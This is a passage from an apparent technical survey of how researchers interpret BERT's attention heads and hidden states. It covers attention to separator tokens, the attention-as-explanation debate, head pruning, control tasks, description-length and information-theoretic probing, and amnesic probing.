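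Fine-tuning hardly changed these results. After training on MNLI, the best head's score for clauses that serve as subjects did rise from 48.1% to 63.0%, which Htut and colleagues took as a sign that a task about meaning encourages longer links. But all the scores for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so the treebank probably contains only 27 such clauses, and the gain would be four clauses.

### Attention to the separator

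Much of BERT's attention does not follow grammatical relations. Clark and colleagues ran 1,000 Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens each through BERT-base. Four heads put more than half of their attention on the previous token, and five put more than half on the next. Some heads in the lower layers spread their attention so widely that a single word typically received no more than 10%. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the SEP token, which occurs twice in each passage and would receive about 1/64 of the attention if it were spread evenly.

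Clark and colleagues proposed that a head attends to SEP when its usual function doesn't apply. The weights must sum to 1, so a head can't attend to nothing. In head 8-10, for example, objects attend to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attend to SEP. Clark and colleagues tested the idea by calculating how strongly a small change in each attention weight would affect BERT's loss on masked words. From layer 5 upwards, changes in the attention to SEP had very little effect. If SEP instead collected information about the whole passage for other heads to use, its own attention should be broad, but over 90% of it goes to the two SEP tokens.

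Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, showed how a head can put a large weight on a token and take almost nothing from it. A head's contribution to token *i* is a weighted sum,

y_i = Σ_j a(i, j) f(x_j)

where x_j is the hidden state of token *j* and f(x_j) is that state after the head's value matrix and output matrix have transformed it. What token *j* adds depends on the length of the whole product a(i, j) f(x_j). If SEP has a weight of 0.6 and a transformed vector of length 0.5, the product has length 0.3. A word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 4 adds 0.8, although its weight is only a third as large.

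In BERT-base, SEP's transformed vector tended to be short where the attention weight on it was large (rank correlation −0.69). The correlation was weaker for CLS (−0.34) and for commas and full stops (−0.25). Earlier studies, including one by Kovaleva and colleagues in 2019, had reported high weights on special tokens and punctuation without accounting for vector length. SEP's short vectors kept its contributions small, which supports the idea that these heads are idle. Researchers later traced some of the extreme values in BERT's hidden states to such heads.

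The correlation was close to zero (−0.06) for all other tokens, so large weights on ordinary words do not cancel out in this way. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, but do not get systematically different weights. Attention maps therefore overstate how much words like *the* contribute to a head's output. The heads that Clark and colleagues identified as specialists would probably still qualify after correcting for this, because vector lengths within a head typically vary by only about 22% around their average. A word with a much larger weight than the others would usually still contribute the most.

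### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a head that takes information from a verb may not affect the model's final answer. This question was already part of a broader dispute about whether attention weights explain predictions. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that the dispute mostly concerned text classifiers with a bidirectional LSTM and a single attention step. Such a classifier uses the attention weights to average the LSTM's hidden states, then predicts a label from the average.

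*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words matter, and very different weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently. On film reviews, the rank correlation between the attention weights and a gradient-based measure was about 0.37. Jain and Wallace also searched for weights as different as possible from the original ones that left the prediction almost unchanged, and they often found them. For one negative review, the model had attended mainly to *waste*, but moving the attention to *was* gave the same prediction. There were exceptions, such as hospital notes of patients with diabetes, where a few words decided the label and changing the weights changed the prediction.

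Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that these alternative weights did not come from any model. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, although the network learns its attention together with its other parts. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention can offer one explanation without being the only possible one. They proposed four tests:

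- They fixed all the weights to be equal. On two news datasets the classifier did almost as well as before, so these datasets can't show whether attention explains anything.
- They retrained the model with different random seeds to see how much the weights vary anyway. For diabetes notes with a negative label they varied widely, which makes the alternatives that Jain and Wallace found there less surprising.
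- They trained a whole model to give the same predictions with different weights. This was possible, but the weights differed less than those that Jain and Wallace had found for single texts.
- They gave the weights to a simpler network that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, the original weights led to an F1 of 0.905 and the weights from the retrained model to 0.700, below the 0.863 for equal weights.

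The last test suggests that the original weights contain information about which words matter. The third confirms that other weights can produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether an explanation has to be plausible to people or faithful to what the model computes, and they advised caution about treating attention as a faithful explanation.

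One of the criticisms clearly applies to BERT too. Jain and Wallace suspected that the LSTM caused the low correlation, because each of its states can contain information from every word in the text. In models that averaged separate word vectors, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. BERT's layers also mix information between words, so when a head in layer 8 attends to *hid*, it draws on a hidden state that may already include information from other words.

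Clark and colleagues answered Jain and Wallace by saying that their own aim was to find out what BERT had learned. A head that follows a grammatical relation is evidence of that, even if the model doesn't always use the head in later tasks. This defence is reasonable, but it leaves open how much the model uses such heads.

### Removing heads

Researchers can test whether a model needs a head by removing it. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, replaced the output of single heads with zeros in two trained models, a BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI and a transformer that translates English into French. In the translation model's encoder, removing a head made a significant difference for only 8 of the 96 heads, and four of those removals improved the translations. In BERT, they could remove all but the best head from any one layer without a significant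 loss of accuracy.

Michel and colleagues then removed heads from the whole network, starting with the least important. They measured a head's importance by multiplying its output by a switch set to 1 and calculating how sensitive the loss was to that switch. They could remove 40% of BERT's heads, or about 58 of 144, and 20% of the translation model's before performance dropped noticeably. Removing more made both models much worse.

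BERT's grammatical heads may still be useful even if removing one has little effect on a task. Merchant and colleagues found that BERT's first three layers are almost enough for MNLI, and most of the grammatical heads are in later layers. A model may not need to find the object of a verb to do well on this task. Removing one head at a time can also hide its importance if other heads do the same job.

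Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also examined what the heads that remained after pruning do. They trained models to translate from English into Russian, German and French, with 48 heads in each encoder. They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. They called it syntactic if it identified the words in a grammatical relation at least 10% more accurately than always choosing the word at the best fixed offset. In every model, one head in the first layer attended mainly to the rarest words in the sentence.

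Voita and colleagues removed heads by multiplying each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then training the encoder further with a penalty on open gates. This training determined which heads remained. They kept the decoder fixed so that it could not compensate for the removed heads.

When Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-to-Russian translation model, its score fell by 0.15 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations on which the full model scored about 30. On film subtitles, which have shorter sentences, 4 heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. Pruning removed the specialised heads last, and a model with 17 heads left still had all the roles the researchers had identified.

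This is better evidence that grammatical heads matter, but it comes from translation models, and the further training makes it harder to interpret. As heads were removed, some positional heads began to follow grammatical relations as well. The 38 removed heads may therefore have been useful in the original model, with the remaining heads learning to take over their functions. Michel and colleagues did not retrain their translation model, which may be one reason it could spare only a much smaller share of its heads.

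### Preventing syntactic attention during training

Removing heads from a finished model can also mislead, because the model may get worse when its other parts have adapted to a head that no longer does anything useful. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, compare such a head to the human tailbone. They trained BERT-base from scratch with three random seeds and tracked how its attention developed, using the best heads to predict links as Clark and colleagues had.

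The accuracy of these links rose abruptly in every run, at the start of a steep drop in the loss that lasted from about 20,000 to 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the models began to improve sharply on BLiMP, a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a minimal pair. The order suggests that grammatical ability depends on syntactic attention. To test this, Chen and colleagues trained further models with an extra term in the loss:

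L = L_MLM + λ Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ D(i)} γ(i, j)

L_MLM is the usual loss for masked words, D(i) is the set of words that depend on word *i*, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between the two words. If λ is positive, the model pays a penalty for attention between grammatically linked words. If it is negative, the model gains from such attention. An automatic parser supplied the links. After 100,000 steps, the models compared as follows:

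| Syntactic attention | Loss on masked words | GLUE (language tasks) | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The drop on BLiMP supports a weaker claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that syntactic attention is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop. Guessing gives 0.50, so the suppressed model kept about 70% of the normal model's advantage over chance. Chen and colleagues accept that it finds other ways to represent some of the grammar. The penalty also made the model worse at predicting words and at general language tasks. Grammatically linked words are often close together and informative about each other, so a model that can't attend to them loses context that is useful for more than grammar.

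Promoting syntactic attention did not improve BLiMP scores, and normally trained models with more syntactic attention were not better at grammar. Suppressing it for only the first 3,000 steps helped slightly, though the benefit faded in longer runs. Chen and colleagues suggest that syntactic attention competes with another strategy, which the model learns more easily when syntactic attention is suppressed. Results were worst on every measure when they lifted the suppression around step 6,000, while the model was partway through learning this other strategy.

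Newer experiments change the output of heads in decoder models. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes 2025 work by Basile and colleagues, who looked for heads associated with particular topics in language models and in models that also process images. Removing heads linked to countries reduced accuracy on geography questions but not on others. Suppressing 32 heads linked to toxic language cut toxic output by 34% to 51%, far more than suppressing random heads did. These heads concern meaning, not grammar, but an effect as selective as the geography result would be strong evidence that BERT has heads specialized for grammatical relations. Neither Michel and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues tested whether removing a head such as 8-10 harms BERT's predictions about verbs and their objects more than its other predictions.

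## Whether a high score belongs to the encoder or to the probe

Most of the evidence about BERT's hidden states comes from probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Even if the hidden states only identified their words and represented no grammar, a large enough probe could memorise that *egg* is usually a noun and *hid* a verb, and so tag most words correctly. A probe's accuracy therefore depends on both what the hidden states represent and what the probe learned from its labels. From 2019 onwards, researchers proposed several ways to separate the two.

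### Labels that a probe can only memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise by training it a second time on labels that have nothing to do with grammar. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. *Bird* might always count as a verb, *hid* as an adjective and *its* as a noun. No rule connects these labels, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and recalling its label. Hewitt and Liang called this a control task, and they called the gap between the two accuracies the probe's selectivity:

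selectivity = accuracy on the linguistic task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose two probes each tag 95 of 100 test words with the right part of speech. On the control task, the first gets 60 right and the second 90, so their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. The second probe's score is weaker evidence about the encoder, because that probe could have achieved most of it by memorising words.

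Hewitt and Liang ran their experiments on ELMo, not BERT, using the first of its two LSTM layers and the Penn Treebank. Besides tagging, they trained probes to find the word that each word depends on. In the control version of this task, each word in the vocabulary is randomly assigned to depend on itself, on the first word of the sentence, or on the last, and it keeps that assignment in every sentence. The bilinear probe in the table scores a pair of words by multiplying their vectors through a learned matrix. The other probes are linear or have one hidden layer of the stated size.

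| Task and probe | Linguistic accuracy | Control accuracy | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Dependencies, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependencies, 1,000 hidden units | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The large network tags parts of speech only 0.1 points better than the linear probe but memorises far more, so memorisation could explain the gain. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to constrain probes, but it did not reliably reduce memorisation. Shrinking the hidden layer, penalising large weights or using fewer training sentences worked better, though only at some settings. The number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe memorises. ELMo's vectors have 1,024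 numbers, so the network with 10 hidden units has about 11,000 weights and the linear probe about 46,000, yet the network memorises more.

Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe tags parts of speech slightly better from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2 against 96.6), but its selectivity is higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggested that the first layer scores higher because word identity is easier to read from it. A probe with a hidden layer was about as accurate on ELMo's second layer as on Proj0, the untrained network from the structural-probe experiments (97.0 against 97.1). Its selectivity was 8.8 on the trained layer and 1.6 on Proj0, so the similar accuracies probably have different sources.

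Accuracy on the control task is an imperfect measure of the probe because it also depends on how easily the probe can identify the word from its vector, which is a property of the encoder. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on a control task, making it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questioned the assumption that accuracy on random labels depends only on the probe.

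Researchers still use control tasks, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents as a baseline for probe accuracy. The random labels have to be assigned according to whatever shortcut a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes hidden states from a model's written-out reasoning, where a state's position can reveal the answer, so it assigns control labels by position instead of by word.

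### Charging the probe for what it has to learn

Two probes can reach the same accuracy with very different amounts of training data. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, built a measure on this difference. They imagined a sender and a receiver who both have the hidden states. Only the sender has the labels, and must transmit them in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the correct label probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits for it, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 2 bits for one quarter.

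In their online code, the sender transmits the labels in portions. Nobody has a trained probe at the start, so the first portion costs the same as random guessing. Both people then train identical probes on that portion, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until all the labels have arrived. With K possible labels and t₁ words in the first portion, the total length is

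L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ portion i+1} log₂ p_i(y_j | h_j)

where p_i is the probe trained on the first *i* portions, and y_j is the label of the word with hidden state h_j.

Suppose eight words are split into portions of two, two and four, and each word has one of four possible labels. The table gives the probability of the correct label, which for simplicity is the same for every word in a portion.

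| Portion | Part of speech: probability | Bits | Control task: probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 2 words | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Next 2 words | 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 4 |
| Last 4 words | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Total | | 6.6 | | 12 |

The first two labels help the probe predict the parts of speech of the next two words. On the control task they don't help, because each word's label is unrelated to the others. After training on all eight words, the two probes might be equally accurate on a test set, but encoding the control labels takes almost twice as many bits as encoding the parts of speech.

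Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers. They used increasing portions of the training data, from 0.1% to all of it. Layer 0 holds ELMo's context-free input vectors.

| ELMo layer | Part-of-speech accuracy | Control accuracy | Part-of-speech code (kilobits) | Control code (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
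| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the random labels than on the real ones. The real label of a word such as *saw* depends on context, which layer 0 lacks, but its random label never changes. The code is still clearly shorter for the real labels, because the probe needs much more data to learn the random ones. Voita and Titov tried ten probe settings on this layer. The probe was more accurate on the random labels in eight of them, but the code for the real part-of-speech labels was shorter in all ten.

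A second method, the variational code, adds the number of bits needed to describe the probe's weights to the number needed to encode the labels. Training then removes units whose weights take more bits to describe than they save on the labels. At layer 1, each probe started with 1,000 units in each of its two hidden layers, counting the inputs to each weight matrix. The part-of-speech probe kept 55 and 35 of them, and the control probe kept 272 and 260. The two codes gave similar results, although one penalizes the amount of data needed and the other penalizes the size of the model.

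Description length also distinguishes trained encoders from untrained ones more sharply than accuracy does. On a different collection of texts, Voita and Titov randomized all of ELMo's weights above layer 0. Tagging accuracy at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the online code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. Parts of speech take fewer bits to encode from layer 1 than from layer 2, so they are easier to learn from layer 1, even though a probe there can also memorise words more easily. The rankings differ because selectivity, unlike description length, penalises a layer for making words easy to identify.

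### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected to the whole attempt to hold probes back. They saw nothing wrong with memorisation, which is part of knowing a language, and they pointed out that control tasks remove the ambiguity that makes real tagging depend on context. In their view, a probe should estimate mutual information, the amount by which a vector R reduces uncertainty about a label T:

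I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the entropy of the labels, −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t), which measures the uncertainty about a label before the vector is known. Four equally likely labels have an entropy of 2 bits. H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known.

Nobody can calculate the remaining uncertainty, H(T | R), directly, but a probe gives an upper bound on it. The probe's average surprisal in bits, measured on enough new data, can't be lower than H(T | R), because no probe can extract information that the vectors lack. A weak probe has higher surprisal, which makes the vectors look less informative than they are. The best estimate therefore comes from the strongest probe available, however complex. For this reason, Pimentel and colleagues called the choice between "the encoder represents it" and "the probe learned it" a false dichotomy.

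Their argument has an awkward consequence. BERT computes its vectors from the sentence S and nothing else, and the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, states that processing can't add information:

I(T; BERT(S)) ≤ I(T; S)

Two different sentences will almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle a sentence could be reconstructed from its vectors. BERT's vectors therefore contain as much information as the text. A perfect probe would do equally well with either, or with the vectors of any other encoder that keeps sentences distinct. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that such a probe would reveal something about language but nothing about BERT.

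They also measured how much context adds in practice. In 11 languages, they trained 50 neural networks on multilingual BERT's hidden states and 50 on fastText, a set of static word vectors, and compared the best network of each kind. The gain is the drop in remaining uncertainty from fastText to BERT, as a share of H(T). For parts of speech, it ranged from −4.2% in Turkish to 8.8% in Korean and was positive in only five languages. For the type of dependency link, it was positive in all 11 languages, but the largest gain was only 12.2%, in English.

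These figures understate how useful BERT is, because knowing the word already removes most of the uncertainty. For English dependency links, H(T) is 4.48 bits. FastText leaves 1.00 bit of uncertainty and BERT leaves 0.45, so BERT removes more than half of what fastText leaves. Some gains are negative, although BERT's vectors identify the word and so in theory can't contain less information than a vector for the word alone. In those cases the probes failed to extract the information from limited training data, and mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract.

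Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defended the original distinction. They wrote the probe's loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; R) + KL(p ‖ q)

where the last term measures how far the probe's predictions *q* are from the true probabilities *p*. A low loss can therefore come from informative vectors or from a probe that fits them well. This is correct, though it doesn't contradict the point that a well-fitted probe needs information to fit.

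Zhu and Rudzicz also argued that selectivity and the gain over static vectors are nearly equivalent ways to choose a probe, and Belinkov accepted this. The evidence that they are nearly equivalent is poor. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlations between the two criteria were only 0.09 to 0.16, depending on the language. Zhu and Rudzicz considered this good agreement because the correlations between accuracy-based and loss-based measurements of the same criterion were just as low. Their proof also assumes that control labels are independent of the vectors, but a control label depends on the word, which the vector usually identifies.

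### Ease of extraction

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, answered the information-theoretic argument with the example of an encrypted document. It contains the same information about its topic as the readable version, since someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. But the readable version is more useful, and an encoder may similarly make grammar easier to extract. Pimentel and colleagues had already acknowledged this possibility and called for a rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

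Some of the same researchers made one proposal in *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020), which argued that neither accuracy nor simplicity is a sensible goal by itself. Judging encoders by the most accurate probe leads back to the data-processing inequality. Judging them by the simplest probes favours one-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the position reserved for the word and 0 everywhere else, because a simple probe can use little besides the word's identity. The researchers therefore trained many probes and kept each one that no other probe beat on both simplicity and accuracy. Plotted by complexity and accuracy, these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier, and the area under it is the encoder's score.

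In part-of-speech tagging, when the researchers measured complexity by the size of the probe's weight matrix, one-hot and fastText vectors beat multilingual BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. They attributed this to the task, since looking up each word's label in the training data tags 86% of English words correctly. They then tested full dependency parsing, using a parser that could not combine context itself, and measured complexity by how well the parser could memorise shuffled links. In English, BERT scored 0.57 and fastText 0.40. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi (0.25 against 0.27), which has a very small treebank.

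The parsing result supports earlier claims that BERT's hidden states make syntax accessible. But the score depends on how researchers define complexity, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledged. They raised the same objection to the variational code, whose length depends on which weights the researcher assumes are likely before training.

A different solution is to decide in advance what kind of probe counts. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines the information that a given family of models V, such as all linear classifiers, can use:

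I_V(R → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | R)

H_V(T) is the lowest average surprise any model in V can achieve without the vector, and H_V(T | R) is the lowest with it. If V contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, processing the vector can increase usable information. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this doesn't violate the data-processing inequality, because the processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

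Hewitt and colleagues used this theory to correct a flaw in comparisons with static vectors. Imagine an encoder that represents the part of speech only for ambiguous words such as *saw*. If static vectors are enough to tag 90 of 100 words and this encoder's vectors are enough to tag 30, subtraction gives the encoder −60, although it may supply all ten answers that the static vectors lack. Conditional probing gives the probe both vectors at once:

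score = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0])

Perf is the probe's performance, B is the static vector, R is the hidden state, and 0 is a string of zeros that replaces the missing hidden state. In the example, the encoder now scores 100 − 90 = 10.

With linear probes on RoBERTa, the simple subtraction suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information that comes from context lasts much deeper into the network. Some of the evidence that parts of speech belong to the early layers may therefore reflect word identity. The correction made less difference for dependency labels and none for named entities or sentiment.

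Conditional probing also settles much of the disagreement about ELMo. For parts of speech, simple subtraction gives 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer is still ahead, but by half as much, so Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that word identity accounted for much of its lead.

### Trees without a trained probe

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, avoided the problem by training no classifier at all. They used BERT's ability to process masked words to measure how much one word matters to another. In *The flightless bird hid its egg*, they would first mask *egg* and record BERT's vector at that position. They would then mask *hid* as well and record the vector for *egg* again. The distance between the two vectors is the impact of *hid* on *egg*:

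f(i, j) = ‖ h_i(mask i) − h_i(mask i and j) ‖

Repeating this for every pair of words gives a table of impacts. A standard parsing algorithm then finds the tree with the largest total impact. Wu and colleagues told the algorithm which word was the root, and did the same for their baselines.

On 1,000 English sentences, the trees from BERT-base gave 41.7% of words the correct head. A chain in which every word depends on the next scored 35.0%, and a BERT with random weights scored 10.2%. BERT-base's lead over the chain was larger when the direction of the links was ignored, with a UUAS of 52.1 against 39.9. Some of the errors in direction come from the dispute over prepositions. For example, the head of *on Sunday* is *on* in the method's tree but *Sunday* in the treebank.

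Reviewers found these scores underwhelming, and the scores are far below those of structural probes. Wu and colleagues replied that BERT had no reason to follow a human annotation scheme, and that their result is only a lower limit on the syntax in BERT. They also tested whether the trees were useful to a system that classifies opinions in reviews. With these trees, the system was about as accurate on laptop reviews as with trees from a conventional parser (75.99% against 76.08%), and slightly more accurate on restaurant reviews (81.21% against 80.98%). But with simple chains instead, it reached 74.39% on laptop reviews and 80.82% on restaurant reviews, so the restaurant result is weak evidence of the trees' quality.

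Training no probe makes the method's failures hard to interpret. One word can affect another because they are close together or related in meaning, and without training, nothing isolates the grammatical part of the effect.

### Predicting the hidden state instead

All the trained probes so far predict a linguistic property from a hidden state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reversed the direction. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the numbers in the hidden state from a list of known features. Its error is the unexplained variance, the share of the variation in the hidden states that the features fail to predict. To measure what one group of features contributes, they remove it, fit the regression again and see how much the error grows:

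contribution of a feature group = error without the group − error with all features

Suppose all the features together leave 40% of the variance unexplained. If 45% is unexplained without syntax and 60% without word vectors, syntax contributes 5 points and word vectors 20. The two contributions are on the same scale, unlike the accuracies of two ordinary probes. Overlapping features are also less of a problem, because syntax's contribution includes only what the word vectors can't predict.

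Shen and colleagues tested BERT-base on about 180,000 word pieces from audiobook transcripts. They represented words by fastText vectors and took syntactic features, such as parts of speech and dependency labels, from an automatic parser. Removing either the word vectors or the syntactic features increased the error, though removing the word vectors increased it more. They concluded that BERT encodes syntax beyond what the words alone explain.

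That conclusion is open to doubt because the syntactic features included the word's position and the sentence's length. BERT's input vectors already encode position, which could account for some of syntax's apparent contribution in the regression. Shen and colleagues also warned that the size and richness of a feature set affect its measured contribution.

The encoding probe's clearest result comes from a version of wav2vec2, a speech model, that was trained further to recognise speakers. Ordinary probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to predicting those layers' hidden states. So a property can be decodable while accounting for very little of the variation in the vectors. That small share could still matter to the model, but the encoding probe can't test whether it does.

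### What a careful probing study should report

Reviewing these disputes, Belinkov found that probes can't support absolute claims about the quality of a representation and are better suited to relative ones, for example that a property is easier to extract from one layer than another. Belinkov advised researchers to define the model, the data and the probe clearly, and to give every score a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound might come from static vectors or an untrained encoder, and the upper bound from human performance or a system built for the task.

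Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to design random labels for whole sentences. For sentence-level properties, Belinkov recommended control datasets, which he had developed with Ravichander and Hovy. With this method, the original model is trained on examples that all have the same value for some property, so the property can't help with the model's task. Probes could sometimes still recover the property from the model's vectors.

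Belinkov did not expect every study to use every method. He recommended that researchers interested in ease of extraction measure the probe's complexity, for example by description length, and that those who design new probes report how accuracy changes with complexity. Methods without trained parameters can avoid some of these problems. He recommended testing whether the model uses a property by changing the model's representations and measuring the effect on its predictions.

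## Deleting or changing information to see whether the model uses it

Controls can show that a probe's score reflects the encoder, but not that the encoder needs the information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated the difference with control datasets for MNLI, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. To make tense useless for the task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, leaving 69,652 training pairs. They did the same with singular subjects and with singular objects. For comparison, they trained other models on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed all the models.

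The models were bidirectional LSTMs and simple sums of word vectors, not BERT. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its hidden states, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, random starting vectors | Property held constant, random starting vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
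| Number of the subject | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Number of the object | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant made almost no difference to the probes' accuracy. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors that the models started from, since accuracy fell sharply with random starting vectors. Even then, the probes beat guessing by about the same margin whether or not the property could help with the task.

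The parser-based rules that sorted the sentences matched existing labels only 88% to 89% of the time, so the "constant" data probably still contained some variation. A test with artificial data avoids this problem. The model had to decide whether two strings of *a*s and *b*s began with the same letter, and half of the strings had a *c* at a random position. A probe detected the *c* well above chance, although the *c* was irrelevant to the task.

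### Removing a property from the hidden states

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed a way to delete a property, called iterative nullspace projection. They first train a linear classifier to predict the property. If it has two values, such as singular and plural, the classifier's weights form one vector *w*, and only the part of a hidden state that lies along *w* affects the answer. They subtract this part from every hidden state *x*:

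x′ = x − (w · x / w · w) w

If *w* is (1, 0) and the hidden state *x* is (3, 2), then *w* · *x* is 3 and *w* · *w* is 1. Subtracting 3 × (1, 0) from *x* leaves (0, 2). Doing the same for every hidden state sets its first coordinate to 0, so the classifier gives them all the same score.

A new classifier might still predict the property from the second coordinate, if plural words tend to have larger values there. The procedure trains another classifier on the altered vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until no linear classifier does better than always choosing the most common label. For a property with *k* values, each round can remove up to *k* directions, so the total grows quickly.

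In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used this procedure to test which properties BERT-base needs to predict words. They deleted one property at a time from the last layer's hidden states, passed the altered states to the output layer, and counted how often it still produced the right word. In the first experiment, the input included that word, so the unaltered model was right 94% of the time. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. All figures except the number of directions are percentages.

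| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Right words after deletion | Right words after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

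The results for phrase boundaries show most clearly that decodable information can go unused. A probe identifies the boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the same answer, but deleting them does not make BERT's word predictions worse. This holds only for the output layer, and Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted and deleted the boundaries from a single layer, predictions suffered most if that layer was in the middle of the network.

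The result for dependency labels is much weaker. Removing 738 directions from BERT-base's 768-dimensional hidden states destroys nearly everything, and the random deletion did almost as much damage. Elazar and colleagues also added the correct labels back to the altered vectors and retrained the output layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 73.8% for dependency labels, so the deletion for dependency labels had removed other information as well.

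Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from deletion (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to establish that the two are unrelated, and leaving out dependency labels would raise the rank correlation to 0.6. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that a high probe score doesn't mean the model uses the information.

When a word was masked, BERT predicted it correctly 57.0% of the time. Deleting information about the 12 parts of speech reduced this to 33.3%, while deleting random directions reduced it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on grammatical words. It dropped from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences the model predicted *rotate* instead of *and*, or *say* instead of *of*.

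### Following grammatical number from subject to verb

In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) used a narrower test than general word prediction, one that BERT can't pass without the property they deleted, grammatical number. They hid *goes* in *The boy that holds the keys goes to the movies* and checked whether BERT-base gave it a higher probability than *go*. Information about number has to move from *boy* to the verb's position. Deleting it at *boy* should therefore hurt performance only before the transfer, and deleting it at the verb's position only afterwards.

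Using nullspace projection to delete number information at the subject reduced the model's accuracy up to layer 8, while deleting it at the verb did so only after layer 9. Probes could read the subject's number almost perfectly in every layer, including the later ones, where deleting it at the subject no longer reduced accuracy.

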